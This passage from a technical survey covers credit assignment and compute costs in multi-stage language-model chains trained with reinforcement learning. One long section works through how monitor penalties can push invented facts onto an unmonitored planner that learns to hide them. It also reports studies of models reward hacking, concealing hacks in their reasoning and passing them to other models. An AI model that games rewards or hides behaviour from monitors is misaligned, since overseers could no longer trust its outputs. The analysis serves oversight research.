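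The exception was a workflow in which an evaluator could return answers to a generator for revision. With separate weights, joint training beat the single model on mathematics at every size. The evaluator learned to return unfinished attempts, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. But when Zeng and colleagues replaced the trained evaluator with a fixed rule that returned every cut-off attempt, the two larger models did about as well as before. For those models, the rule reproduced most of the revision loop's gain, and the generator's training accounted for the rest. In the middle-sized model, the trained generator's second attempts succeeded more often than those of a model trained alone and given the same retries.

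### Shared and separate weights

Withholding and freezing both work as described only if the stages have separate weights. Suppose that one model plays every role, with a different prompt for each, and that stage $k$'s message earns a credit of $c_k$. To a first approximation, the resulting update changes the log-probability of another stage's message $m_j$ by

$$\eta\, c_k\; \psi_k \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m_j \mid h_j).$$

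When the planner and writer share weights, a penalty withheld from the planner can still change it through the writer's updates. If the gradients for their two messages point in similar directions, rewarding one message also makes the other more likely. The planner can't be frozen while the writer trains, because any change to the writer's weights also changes the planner's. MMOA-RAG uses one model for all three stages to save computation and storage, so the penalty for a badly formatted document list also changes the weights used to rewrite questions.

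Training a shared model for one role doesn't necessarily make it good at the others. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement*, studied a model that attempts a task, reflects on the attempt, and edits a list of tips for its next try. They trained one copy only to attempt tasks, then used it in all three roles. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, it solved fewer tasks in eight attempts with the tips than in eight independent attempts without them. This copy had become better at the tasks without learning to write helpful tips. A copy trained in all three roles did better than the first copy's independent attempts.

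Developers can give each stage its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen base model, to separate the stages without storing several complete models. Zeng and colleagues compared one shared adapter with one per role. The table gives percentage accuracy on mathematics for a workflow in which three copies of the model answer and an aggregator chooses among their answers or combines them.

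| Parameters | One adapter per role | Shared adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 50.9 | 46.5 |
| 4 billion | 68.2 | 59.4 |

Each figure comes from one training run, and Zeng and colleagues treat differences below about two points as ties. They trace the shared adapter's slower learning to GRPO's division by message length, which favours short verdicts over long solutions, so the shared weights learn mostly from the role that makes the final decision. After the roles were reweighted, the shared adapter learned as fast as separate adapters and reached the same peak accuracy, so sharing was not the main problem.

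With separate adapters, accuracy could fall after its peak. The three answering copies shared one adapter, which took a step for each copy in every training round. Merging those steps delayed the decline.

Other comparisons also show no universal winner. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a searcher and a generator learned slightly faster at first with a shared adapter, but separate adapters later overtook it and their lead kept growing. Zeng and colleagues note that in *Stronger-MAS* (2025), the better choice depended on the task and model size.

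## Which methods push unwanted behaviour onto the less-monitored stage

A penalty based on what a monitor detects can shift unwanted behaviour to a stage that can earn the same reward unmonitored. The credit method determines whether that stage learns the behaviour. No published experiment appears to compare credit methods by where unwanted behaviour ends up, so any ranking of them has to be derived theoretically. Experiments on single models and on teams that were not trained together can test parts of the derivation.

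### The invented note

Suppose a planner reads some documents and gives the writer a note of facts to use. The grader sees only the writer's answer and gives higher grades for specific details. A note that contains only what the documents say leads to an average reward of 0.6, while one that fills the gaps with plausible invented dates and figures leads to a grade of 1. A monitor reads the answer and deducts 0.8 if it detects an invention. If the planner labels the invention as a guess, the writer hedges and the monitor catches it 90% of the time, compared with 10% without the label.

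| Note | Grade | Chance of being caught | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.6 | – | 0.60 |
| Invented, labelled | 1 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Invented, unlabelled | 1 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

Compared with a supported note, an invented one lowers the planner's reward by 0.32 if the planner labels it as invented and raises it by 0.32 if not, so the monitor deters only labelled inventions.

Some graders reward made-up details. In one experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a single model learned to write biographies for a reward that included separate scores for detail and correctness. When it trained without a monitor, its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. It padded the biographies with dates, institutions and award years, many of them false.

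Subtracting a valid baseline from the planner's reward doesn't change the expected gaps between the three notes, because the first condition for a baseline requires its expected value to be the same for all of them. If the writer alone would earn 0.5, removal credit gives the supported note +0.10, the labelled invention −0.22 and the unlabelled invention +0.42. The unlabelled invention is still 0.32 better than the supported note and 0.64 better than the labelled invention. The same holds for resampling, an exact value network and C3's reruns. These methods can show more clearly that the planner's note raised the reward, but they can't show that it did so by getting past the monitor.

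The rewards alone may not show which stage is responsible. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that two systems can have identical policies and reward distributions even though one agent's output affects the expected reward in only one of them.

### From credit to behaviour

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for how training changes any trait of a model's outputs. Let $s$ score how strongly a message shows the trait, and let $\omega$ be the message's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait level $T$ then changes by

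$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, for the case where each individual keeps its trait. Training increases a trait that is more common in the messages it makes more likely, even if the trait doesn't cause the reward.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the formula on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward was the same in every setting, but the trait rose when it correlated positively with an action's quality and fell when it correlated negatively. They then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, rewarding only correct answers. During training, the formula closely tracked how far wrong hints swayed the model's answers.

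In a chain with separate weights, one could measure this covariance at each stage. Displacement would appear as a negative covariance for the behaviour in the writer and a positive one in the planner. However, Soubki and colleagues use a fixed set of prompts, whereas the writer's prompts change as the planner learns. The writer can therefore repeat inventions more often without any change in its own weights, because more of the notes contain them.

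Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. It is only indirectly relevant to displacement because it describes changes within one model, not the movement of a trait from one model to another. Applying it to a chain would require measuring the pressures on each stage and accounting for the changing inputs.

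### How far training goes

Many training set-ups penalise a model for drifting from its original version. If $p_0(m)$ is the original probability of a note, $r(m)$ its expected reward and $\beta$ the weight on drift, the best policy for a planner whose writer stays fixed is

$$p(m) \propto p_0(m)\, e^{r(m)/\beta}.$$

This formula has no baseline term. Suppose the original planner writes 90% supported notes, 9% labelled inventions and 1% unlabelled inventions. The next table shows its mix of notes after training, as percentages in the order supported / labelled / unlabelled. A smaller $\beta$ lets training change the planner more.

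| $\beta$ | Without the monitor's penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.9 / 40.6 / 4.5 | 93.0 / 1.9 / 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 14.2 / 77.3 / 8.6 | 78.3 / 0.3 / 21.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 / 89.7 / 10.0 | 13.0 / 0.0 / 87.0 |

With light training, the penalty cuts inventions from 45% of notes to 7% and barely increases the hidden ones. With heavy training, 87% of the planner's notes still contain inventions, and the planner no longer labels any of them. A monitor and penalty that look effective in a short run can therefore fail in a longer one.

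A run can also appear to improve just before it gets worse. This happens in a planner that has one adjustable weight for each kind of note and no drift penalty, and that follows the exact gradient in very small steps. At first, even unlabelled inventions become rarer, falling from 1% of notes to about 0.6%, while labelled ones fall from 9% to just over 1%. The early updates mostly move probability away from labelled inventions, and nearly all of it goes to the supported notes because they are so common. Once the labelled inventions are almost gone, the unlabelled ones start to rise. Unlabelled inventions have the highest credit throughout, so a kind of note can become rarer even while it has the highest credit.

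A less noisy signal could bring the chain to that point sooner, because it allows larger training steps whether or not the reward measures what the developers want. This speed-up isn't guaranteed, since more precise credit can come with noisier updates, as in C3's trees. Noise is a poor safeguard because it also slows useful learning.

### Standardisation and clipping

Methods that break the conditions for a valid baseline can change these incentives, and dividing by the group's standard deviation changes them in an important way. Imagine a group of eight runs in which seven supported notes earn exactly 0.6 and one note contains an unlabelled invention. If the monitor misses the invention, its standardised credit is $+\sqrt{7}$, or about +2.65. If the monitor catches it, the credit is −2.65. The average is

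$$0.9 \times 2.65 - 0.1 \times 2.65 = +2.12.$$

If the penalty is ten times as large, the invention's expected reward without standardisation falls to 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.2, well below that of a supported note, and the planner learns to avoid it. With standardisation, the invention's average credit is still +2.12, because no run in a group of eight can score below −2.65, whatever its penalty. A developer who uses GRPO or another method that standardises rewards this way can't make up for a weak monitor by raising the penalty. In this example, the monitor would have to catch more than half of the unlabelled inventions for the planner to learn to avoid them.

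Clipping has a milder effect. PPO and GRPO stop pushing a message's probability upward once it has risen by a set fraction, often 20%, within one round of updates. A note that makes up 1% of the planner's output can then rise to about 1.2%, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. This slows the growth of rare behaviours but doesn't reverse it. At 20% a round, a note could go from 1% to 50% in 22 rounds. Li and colleagues caution that clipping only approximates a real limit on how far the policy moves.

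### Other biased signals

StraTA's best-half rule, applied to the planner's notes, would remove the monitor's occasional catches from the credit. An unlabelled invention would almost always have at least four uncaught runs out of eight, so its credit would be 1.00 instead of 0.92. For the invention to earn less credit than a supported note, the monitor would have to catch it about 75% of the time, compared with 50% under a plain average.

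MALT's cut-off of 0.5 would classify both supported notes (0.60) and unlabelled inventions (0.92) as correct, and labelled inventions (0.28) as incorrect. Training on these classifications would teach the planner to stop labelling its inventions, though it would not favour inventions over supported notes.

Shapley values can reward an invention that the full chain punishes. Suppose a third stage, a checker, removes most inventions, so that an invented note earns 0.5 with the checker and 1 without it, while a supported note earns 0.6 either way. With the same weights as for the bold and cautious plans, switching from a supported note to an invented one changes the planner's credit by

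$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5-0.6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1-0.6) \approx +0.03.$$

The planner would earn credit for inventions that succeed only when nobody checks them.

With COSAC, the result depends on how the developers sort the messages. Suppose the planner's categories are only "supported" and "invented", and the writer's categories don't record labels. The fitted model then gives all inventions the same value. At the original ratio of nine labelled inventions to one unlabelled, that value is 0.34, so COSAC would discourage both kinds even though the unlabelled kind earns 0.92. This error in the reward model happens to remove the incentive to hide inventions, but finer categories, or added terms for pairs of categories, could improve the fit and restore that incentive.

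### Measured and unmeasured tasks

Economists have studied the same problem in the design of jobs. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity or clear speech. Stronger incentives for the measured task can therefore leave the employer worse off.

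Let $t_1$ be the worker's effort on a measured task and $t_2$ the effort on an unmeasured one. The employer's benefit is $B(t_1,t_2)$, the worker's private cost is $C(t_1,t_2)$, and subscripts denote derivatives, so $B_1$ is the benefit of slightly more effort on the first task. Pay rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. The worker chooses efforts so that $C_1 = \alpha$ and $C_2 = 0$, and the best rate of pay for the employer is

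$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + \rho\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. The main argument is in the numerator. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, $C_{12}$ is positive, and measured effort partly displaces effort on the unmeasured task. Suppose both tasks are equally valuable, $C_{11} = C_{22} = 1$ and $C_{12} = 0.8$. Even with no noise, the best rate of pay is then only 0.2. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the best rate is zero or negative.

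The policy gradient is risk-neutral, so the risk term in the denominator does not apply to a chain of models, but the substitution term in the numerator does. A model has no private cost of effort, but substitution still occurs because its probabilities must add up to one. A penalty that makes labelled inventions less likely must make something else more likely, and some of that probability goes to unlabelled inventions.

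Holmstrom and Milgrom also argue that employers should give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers, so that those with the easily measured tasks can have strong incentives and the others weak ones. For a chain in which the monitor reads only answers, this would mean training the writer hard on the final reward and giving the planner little or no incentive from it. The parallel is imperfect because the planner's work determines much of what the monitor measures in the writer's output. A writer under strong incentives can still learn to make the most of whatever a weakly trained planner supplies.

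### Withholding the penalty from the planner

Leaving the monitor's penalty out of the planner's reward raises that reward to 1 for both kinds of invention. Hiding an invention then earns the planner nothing extra, but its gain from inventing at all rises from 0.32 to 0.40. A path-specific objective that holds the monitor's verdict fixed has the same effect here.

The planner's reward is now the same as if there were no penalty, so the middle column of the drift table gives its results. At $\beta = 0.1$, 86% of its notes contain inventions, compared with 22% when the penalty applies to it. But nine in ten of those inventions are labelled, whereas nearly all the inventions in the 22% are hidden. Anyone who reads the plans can therefore see what the planner is doing, but this is useful only if someone reads them.

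The writer still incurs the penalty. When it reads a labelled invention, it can keep the hedge and earn 0.28, drop the invention and earn about 0.6, or state the invention as fact and earn 0.92. Training would favour stating it as fact, which would move the concealment to the writer even though the monitor reads its answers. The monitor would find the concealment easily if it compared the answer with the note, but not if it read the answer alone.

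If the planner and writer have separate weights, freezing the planner prevents training from moving the unwanted behaviour into its notes, though the writer can still learn to exploit those notes. Freezing the writer and training only the planner instead puts all the pressure from the final reward on the stage that the monitor doesn't read.

### Grading the planner's notes

A stage grader that reads the notes can deter the planner from inventing things in them. Suppose it adds a penalty of 0.8 to the planner's reward whenever it catches an unlabelled invention, which happens with probability $c$. The expected reward for such a note is then $0.92 - 0.8c$, which is less than 0.6 only if $c$ is above 0.4. If the developers have also withheld the final monitor's penalty, the expected reward is $1 - 0.8c$, so $c$ must be above 0.5.

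If the grader also penalises labelled inventions and catches them more easily than unlabelled ones, it adds to the reward for hiding inventions. If it exempts them, the final monitor still lowers their expected reward, so labelling an invention earns the planner more only when $c$ is above 0.8. Withholding the final penalty means that a labelled invention earns 1 and an unlabelled one earns $1 - 0.8c$, so any chance of detection favours the label. Supported notes still earn only 0.6, so the planner learns to label its inventions but not to stop making them.

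Replacing the planner's reward, as MONA and MAPPA do, removes the planner's incentive to write notes that get inventions past the final monitor. However, the planner can still learn to write inventions that its own overseer rates highly.

*MarsRL* (2025) trains a solver, verifiers and correctors with a separate reward for each role. The solver and correctors are rewarded when their own solutions match a reference answer, and the verifiers when they judge a solution correctly. A verifier's reward doesn't depend on what a corrector does with its criticism, so training doesn't reward the verifier for helping a corrector fool the grader. However, this design needs a reference for every stage's output, and references are rarely available for plans and notes.

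Experiments on single models confirm that detection quality can matter more than the penalty itself. *hacktrace* (2026) trained a coding model with a penalty based on a detector that reads the model's internal states, and compared it with one based on the model's self-reports. After longer training at one penalty weight, 0.0% of the passing programs cheated under the internal-state penalty and 50.9% under the self-report penalty. At half that weight, the internal-state penalty did worse. A detector based on which words appeared in the code failed because the model changed its wording, which hid the behaviour within a single model's output.

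Higher penalties help when the detector works. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), raising the penalty for detected hacking lowered its rate on HumanEval from 0.38 to 0.15. But the model had no second stage for the behaviour to move to. The nearest parallel to such a stage is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Drori and colleagues reported in 2025 that penalising only the final output can make that reasoning less revealing.

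### Spread without a training signal

Unwanted behaviour can also pass from one stage to another without any update to either stage's weights. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained coding models against a test program that a submission could cause to report a false pass. The models learned to exploit this flaw. Their written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks in two Qwen models and nearly all of them in a Llama and a Gemma model, although nothing in the reward favoured concealment.

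Hu and colleagues then had these models write plans for other models that had not had this training. Some of the plans contained the hack, and those other models implemented it. The hack also spread through code. After seeing five submissions from one hacking model, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced confirmed hacks in 73.0% of its own submissions to other tasks, Claude Opus 5 in 15.7% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%.

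This supports one claim in the argument about displacement, that a downstream model may carry out a bad plan without having learned the behaviour itself. It doesn't measure displacement, because no penalty on the coder caused the hack to appear in the plan. Code review by either the coder or a separate verifier reduced the number of hacks delivered, but verifiers sometimes also rejected honest solutions.

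In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied what agents saw of their teammates' work across 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and nearly all copied one labelled "accepted". Credit signals change what a model learns but don't affect what it copies from its input during a run. Even a perfect signal would therefore not stop the copying until training had changed how the models respond to such examples.

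### The methods compared

The next table applies each method to the invented note. The second column shows how much the planner gains from writing an unlabelled invention instead of a supported note, and the third shows how much it gains from leaving the label off. The methods are ordered roughly from least to most pressure on an unread planner to hide, assuming that the models have separate weights and the monitor reads only the answer.

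| Method | Gain from inventing | Gain from hiding | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner frozen | – | – | No change in the planner; the writer may exploit its notes |
| Approval only (MONA, MAPPA's upstream stages) | Set by the overseer | Set by the overseer | Whatever the overseer likes, including inventions it misses |
| Own reference for each role (*MarsRL*) | None if the reference exposes it | None if the reference exposes it | Correct work at each stage, where a reference exists |
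| Penalty withheld, or path-specific objective | +0.40 | 0 | More invention, with no reason to hide it |
| Shared reward plus a grader that penalises only unlabelled inventions | 0.32 − 0.8$c$ | 0.64 − 0.8$c$ | Supported notes if $c$ is above 0.4 |
| COSAC, MAAC and Optimas | Depends on the fitted model | Depends on the fitted model | Close to shared reward when the model is accurate |
| Shared reward, RLOO, MAGRPO, MAPPO with exact values | +0.32 | +0.64 | Hidden invention |
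| Removal credit without normalisation, C3, JHiMA-WebRL | +0.32, up to a constant factor | +0.64, up to the same factor | Hidden invention, perhaps sooner |
| SEPO | About as for shared reward | About as for shared reward | Hidden invention; self-ratings take over when all runs agree |
| GRPO, CCPO, D-GRPO, TreeMem | Positive | Positive | Hidden invention, even with a very large penalty |
| SHARP | Positive | Positive | As for GRPO, and fewer cross-checks between workers |
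| Shapley value by deletion | +0.16 with two stages | +0.32 with two stages | With a checker, inventions that the checker would remove |
| MALT's labels | 0 | Only unlabelled inventions count as correct | Leaving off the label |
| StraTA's best-half rule | +0.40 | +0.64 | Hidden invention, unless the monitor catches about 75% |
| Writer frozen, planner trained on shared reward | +0.32 | +0.64 | Hidden invention, with all learning in the planner |

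The lower half of the order is less certain than the upper half because it depends on the numbers in the example. If the monitor caught 60% of unlabelled inventions, for instance, those inventions would earn 0.52. Shared reward and every valid baseline would then favour supported notes, but the best-half rule would still favour the inventions.

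## What each method costs in compute

Several methods that reduce the planner's incentive to hide inventions need an extra grader, and several that measure its contribution more precisely need extra runs. The compute required depends mostly on how many messages the stages write, how many final results need grading, how many calls are made to stage graders, and how many models are held in memory during training.

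### Formulas for K stages and N runs

With plain shared reward, each of $K$ stages writes one message per run and the grader scores one result, so $N$ runs require $KN$ messages and $N$ grades.

Removing stage $k$ leaves the earlier messages in place, but the $K-k$ later stages must write new ones. Doing this for every stage except the last adds $K(K-1)/2$ messages and $K-1$ grades to each run. Resampling takes more compute because the stage itself also writes a new message and the last stage can be resampled too. The table gives the totals. Its Shapley row assumes that every group of stages can produce an answer.

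| Method | Messages | Final grades | Stage-grader calls | Models besides the stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | $KN$ | $N$ | 0 | – |
| Shared reward with a learned critic | $KN$ | $N$ | 0 | Critic |
| Shared reward plus stage graders | $KN$ | $N$ | $KN$ | Grader |
| Removal of each stage but the last | $NK(K+1)/2$ | $NK$ | 0 | – |
| Resampling, $M$ alternatives per stage | $N[K+MK(K+1)/2]$ | $N(1+KM)$ | 0 | – |
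| Exact Shapley values, nothing reused | $NK\,2^{K-1}$ | $N(2^K-1)$ | 0 | – |
| Tree with $b$ branches per stage | $b+b^2+\dots+b^K$ | $b^K$ | 0 | – |
| COSAC, $L$ continuations | $N[K+LK(K-1)/2]$ | $N$ | 0 | Small text encoder for free text |

The compute needed grows in proportion to the number of stages for shared reward, roughly with the square of that number for removal, and exponentially for Shapley values and full trees. For a ten-stage chain and eight runs, shared reward needs 80 messages, removal 440, and exact Shapley values 40,960. A full two-branch tree over ten stages has 1,024 final results and 2,046 messages, so a developer with enough compute for only eight results has to choose three stages at which to branch.

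### Three stages and eight runs

The ranking of the methods by compute depends on which steps need the most. The next table uses $K=3$ and $N=8$ and measures compute in units of one ordinary message. A first-stage message takes ten units in the "long plans" column, and a last-stage message takes ten in the "long answers" column. In the "slow tests" column, every message takes one unit and every final grade takes 20. Grading counts as zero in the other columns. Resampling uses one alternative per stage, and COSAC uses four continuations.

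| Method | Messages by stage | Grades | Equal lengths | Long plans | Long answers | Slow tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-branch tree | 2 + 4 + 8 | 8 | 14 | 32 | 86 | 174 |
| Shared reward | 8 + 8 + 8 | 8 | 24 | 96 | 96 | 184 |
| Removal | 8 + 16 + 24 | 24 | 48 | 120 | 264 | 528 |
| Resampling | 16 + 24 + 32 | 32 | 72 | 216 | 360 | 712 |
| Exact Shapley values | 32 + 32 + 32 | 56 | 96 | 384 | 384 | 1,216 |
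| COSAC | 8 + 40 + 72 | 8 | 120 | 192 | 768 | 280 |

COSAC uses the most compute of any method when messages are all the same length. When answers are long, it uses twice as much as exact Shapley values, because most of its continuations end in a long answer. When tests are slow, it uses less compute than every method except the tree and shared reward, so it would suit a chain whose results people grade or whose programs take an hour to test.

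The tree uses the least compute in every column, but the margin varies widely. It needs fewer early messages than shared reward but just as many last-stage messages and grades, so it uses a third as much compute as shared reward when plans are long and almost as much when answers are long or tests are slow. It also has only two first-stage samples, while every other method in the table has at least eight.

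Much of the compute for Shapley values goes to writing the same text repeatedly. If each group of stages reuses what a smaller group has already written, every new group needs only one new message, and the total falls from 96 messages to 56. If only groups that include the last stage can produce an answer, the number of grades also falls, from 56 to 32. For three stages, this is only slightly more compute than removal needs. For ten, Shapley values still need 1,023 messages per run, compared with 55 for removal.

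Stage graders add 24 calls, or 16 if the final grade is enough for the last stage. If a call uses as much compute as a message, shared reward with 24 grader calls takes 48 units, the same as removal. But a developer may want a grader much larger than the models it grades. If each call takes five units, the total is 144, more than any other method in the "equal lengths" column.

Reusing text saves some of the compute spent on processing input as well as on generating text. A model processes its whole input before it generates text, and it can store the intermediate results. Four answers to the same plan can share the stored results for the question and the plan, while answers to four different plans can share only those for the question. The stored results depend on the model's weights, so a writer with its own weights cannot use the planner's stored results.

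### Memory

Training a model takes several times the memory of running it, because each trainable weight also needs a gradient and, with the common AdamW optimiser, two running averages. Fully training three stages therefore requires three sets of weights, gradients and averages. With adapters, only the small set of added weights needs gradients and averages.

A learned critic has to train alongside the stages. A stage grader usually doesn't, so it takes up less memory than a trained model of the same size, and none at all if the developer calls it through another company's service. A penalty for drifting from the original model needs a frozen copy of that model, whichever credit method the developer uses. (With adapters, the base model can serve as the copy.)

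COSAC's coding version stores a small frozen encoder, the centres of its message groups and the running sums for its regression. Deshmukh and colleagues put everything except the encoder at about 1.4 megabytes per task. Solving the regression for its 416 coefficients takes roughly 70 million multiplications, far fewer than a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs to write one token.

### Reported costs

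C3's two-stage tree has two plans and eight answers, so it needs 10 messages per question, while eight separate runs need 16. Chen and colleagues counted 120.0 million training tokens for C3, 191.9 million for MAPPO and 213.6 million for MAGRPO in their training runs with long messages. Each training run covered 10,000 questions, counting repeats. C3 and MAPPO both averaged about 1,200 tokens per message, so C3 used 37% fewer tokens because it needed fewer messages. C3 also used 44% fewer tokens than MAGRPO, but that comparison is less meaningful because MAGRPO's messages ran to the length limit after its training broke down.

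With three stages, C3 used 418.4 million tokens, 32% fewer than MAPPO (616.1 million) and 40% fewer than MAGRPO (703.1 million). A two-branch tree requires 42% fewer messages than eight separate runs, but the reduction in tokens will be smaller if the last stage handles the most text.

Deshmukh and colleagues implement C3 differently, and their version needs many more grades. It first makes $N$ ordinary runs and then reruns the chain from every stage of each one, which takes $N(1+KM)$ grades. In the even-or-odd game, with two agents and two reruns per agent, C3 needed five times as many graded runs as the other methods. Under an equal budget it made 12 updates while they made 60, so its high regret there is partly due to the extra runs this version requires. The tree that Chen and colleagues trained with adds no grades.

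For each question, CCPO generates four joint runs and four solo answers, which take 12 messages and 8 grades. Shared reward with four joint runs takes 8 messages and 4 grades. Li and colleagues describe the extra compute as additional verifier calls and say that their comparisons do not give each method equal compute. In mathematics, though, the verifier only compares the final answer with a reference, so generating the four solo answers probably accounts for nearly all the extra compute. Shared reward would have used the same number of messages as CCPO with six runs per question. SEPO doesn't need solo answers or grades for them, but each stage has to rate itself and its partner.

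COSAC's extra compute all goes to generating text. In the coding experiment, its stages generated 10,080 messages in one training run, compared with 1,440 for MAGRPO. COSAC doesn't train on the extra messages, so they don't need the backward pass that computes gradients, which takes more compute than generation. For the science questions, Deshmukh and colleagues limited COSAC to three hours of computing time and MAGRPO to an hour and a half, but these limits are not measured running times.

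The bandit results depended on far more sampling. With ten agents and 64 continuations, COSAC drew 2,880 picks for each graded run on top of the original ten, which reduced regret by 18%. Picking from a table of four actions takes almost no compute, but the same ratio of extra to original picks would be prohibitive for language models.

The number of runs MALT generates per question grows with the cube of its branching factor. Three branches give 27 runs and take 39 messages per question, while six would give 216 runs and take 258 messages. Running the three-branch tree on all 7,500 training questions in the MATH benchmark produces 202,500 graded answers, but Motwani and colleagues report only about 2,000 to 6,000 labelled pairs per model and benchmark. Many comparisons yield no pair because all the messages fall on the same side of the cut-off.

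MALT builds this tree before training, so one base model with three prompts writes all the messages. The developer needs only one model in memory at that point and can run many branches in parallel. Methods that train on fresh runs have to keep sampling as the models change. But sampling once doesn't necessarily use less compute, because the MATH tree would contain 292,500 messages, almost three times as many as C3's stages generated in the whole two-stage training run with long messages.

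SHARP and MAPPA do not fit the formulas exactly because their agents can take a varying number of turns. SHARP needs at least one new answer and one more grade for every worker call it masks, so training takes more compute when the planner creates more subtasks. MAPPA needs one coach call for every action, so its incentive to take more turns would also increase the compute needed for grading.

### Cost at equal accuracy

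A run that uses little compute is not useful if its credit is too noisy. Chen and colleagues' measurements let us estimate how much compute it takes to rank opening messages equally well in chains of different lengths. The table covers only the opening stage, with four alternative messages and a target expected correlation of 0.5 between two independent rankings.

| Chain | Runs per alternative | Messages | Final grades |
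|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stages | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 stages | 11 | 92 | 44 |
| 5 stages | 15 | 244 | 60 |
| 10 stages | 65 | about 2,340 | 260 |

The ten-stage chain needs roughly 200 times as many messages as the two-stage chain. A factor of nine comes from each run having nine later stages instead of one. Most of the rest comes from the small differences between the ten-stage chain's opening messages. It would rarely make sense to use that much compute to find out which restatement of a problem is slightly better, and a developer could leave such a stage on shared reward or freeze it.

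A noisy grader raises these numbers further. Chen and colleagues note that when a model or a person grades the results, variation in the grader's judgment adds to the variation between runs. The chains whose results take the most work to grade may therefore also need the most grades.

Training the critic that Chen and colleagues compared with C3 took 6,400 finished runs, as many as C3 uses on 400 questions. After that, the critic would need fewer runs per question than C3, but more training data did not bring it close to C3's accuracy, and its predictions would go out of date as the chain trained.

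The update variances in the example of sound plans and careful writing also affect how much compute each design needs. Averaging over more questions reduces an update's variance in proportion, so a design with twice the variance needs twice as many questions to reach the same variance. The next table shows how many messages each design needs to match the update variance of eight separate runs. The last two columns count a plan as ten units and an answer as one.

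| Design | Planner | Writer | Planner, long plans | Writer, long plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate runs | 16 | 16 | 88 | 88 |
| Four plans, two answers each | 19 | 28 | 75 | 112 |
| Two plans, four answers each | 47 | 21 | 131 | 58 |

When the lengths are equal, the trees no longer reduce compute per question for either stage. With long plans, one tree uses less compute for the planner and the other uses less for the writer. But developers who train both stages on the same runs need the larger amount in each row, so separate runs still use the least compute in this example.

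Removal can be even less efficient. In the earlier case where subtracting a solo run more than doubled the variance of CCPO's signal, CCPO would need about three and a half times as many messages as shared reward, and between four and five times as many grades, to train the Thinker equally well.

A tree can still do better in practice. In the training runs with long messages, C3 raised the average score on four benchmarks from 63.0% to 65.3%, while MAPPO raised it to 64.2%. C3 gained about twice as much as MAPPO with 37% fewer tokens, but this comparison rests on only one training run per method.

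### Cost in use

The critics, reruns, continuations and stage graders are needed only during training. After that, the chain generates $K$ messages per request whichever method trained it, so the compute per request differs only if training changed the length of the messages. In a heavily used chain, the compute spent answering requests soon exceeds the differences in training compute. C3 used 60,000 fewer messages than MAPPO in the run with long messages, and a two-stage chain generates that many in answering 30,000 requests.

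For compute at inference, the more important question is whether the chain is worth running at all. MALT's best results come from running its three stages three times and taking a majority vote, so each answer takes nine messages. The table compares different ways of using the same number of messages, giving accuracy in per cent from Motwani and colleagues' results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

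| System | Messages per question | MATH | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 1 | 49.5 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| One untrained model, three votes | 3 | 52.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 |
| One model trained on correct answers, three votes | 3 | 54.0 | 78.8 | 84.8 |
| MALT, one pass | 3 | 52.3 | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| Three untrained models debating for three rounds | 9 | 52.0 | 71.3 | 86.8 |
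| Untrained chain, three votes | 9 | 53.5 | 79.0 | 87.0 |
| MALT, three votes | 9 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 90.5 |

With three messages per question, the trained chain is no better than asking one model three times. With nine, it scores 2.5 to 3.8 points higher than the untrained chain. These scores are averages over four random subsets of the test questions and typically vary by two or three points between subsets, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a difference. Adding the Thinker to CCPO's chains doubles the number of messages and raises MATH500 scores by 1.4 to 4.6 points.

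Oversight methods also differ in whether they use compute during training or afterward. A stage grader used to train the planner not to invent facts adds no compute after training, while a monitor that reads the planner's notes adds a call to every request it checks. If a chain answers a million requests, checking the notes for 1% of them takes 10,000 calls.

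## Testing which stage carries a behaviour after training

A developer who keeps a copy of each stage from before training can later find out which stage learned a behaviour. A swap test runs the chain with every combination of old and new stages and counts how often the behaviour appears in each. A planner and a writer give four combinations. The rates here are made up for illustration:

| | Old writer | New writer |
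|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 5% | 6% |
| New planner | 30% | 35% |

The new planner adds 25 points with the old writer and 29 with the new one, an average of 27. The new writer adds 1 point with the old planner and 5 with the new one, an average of 3. The interaction is the gap between the planner's two effects, which is 4 points. If $p_{ab}$ is the rate with planner $a$ and writer $b$ (0 for old, 1 for new), then

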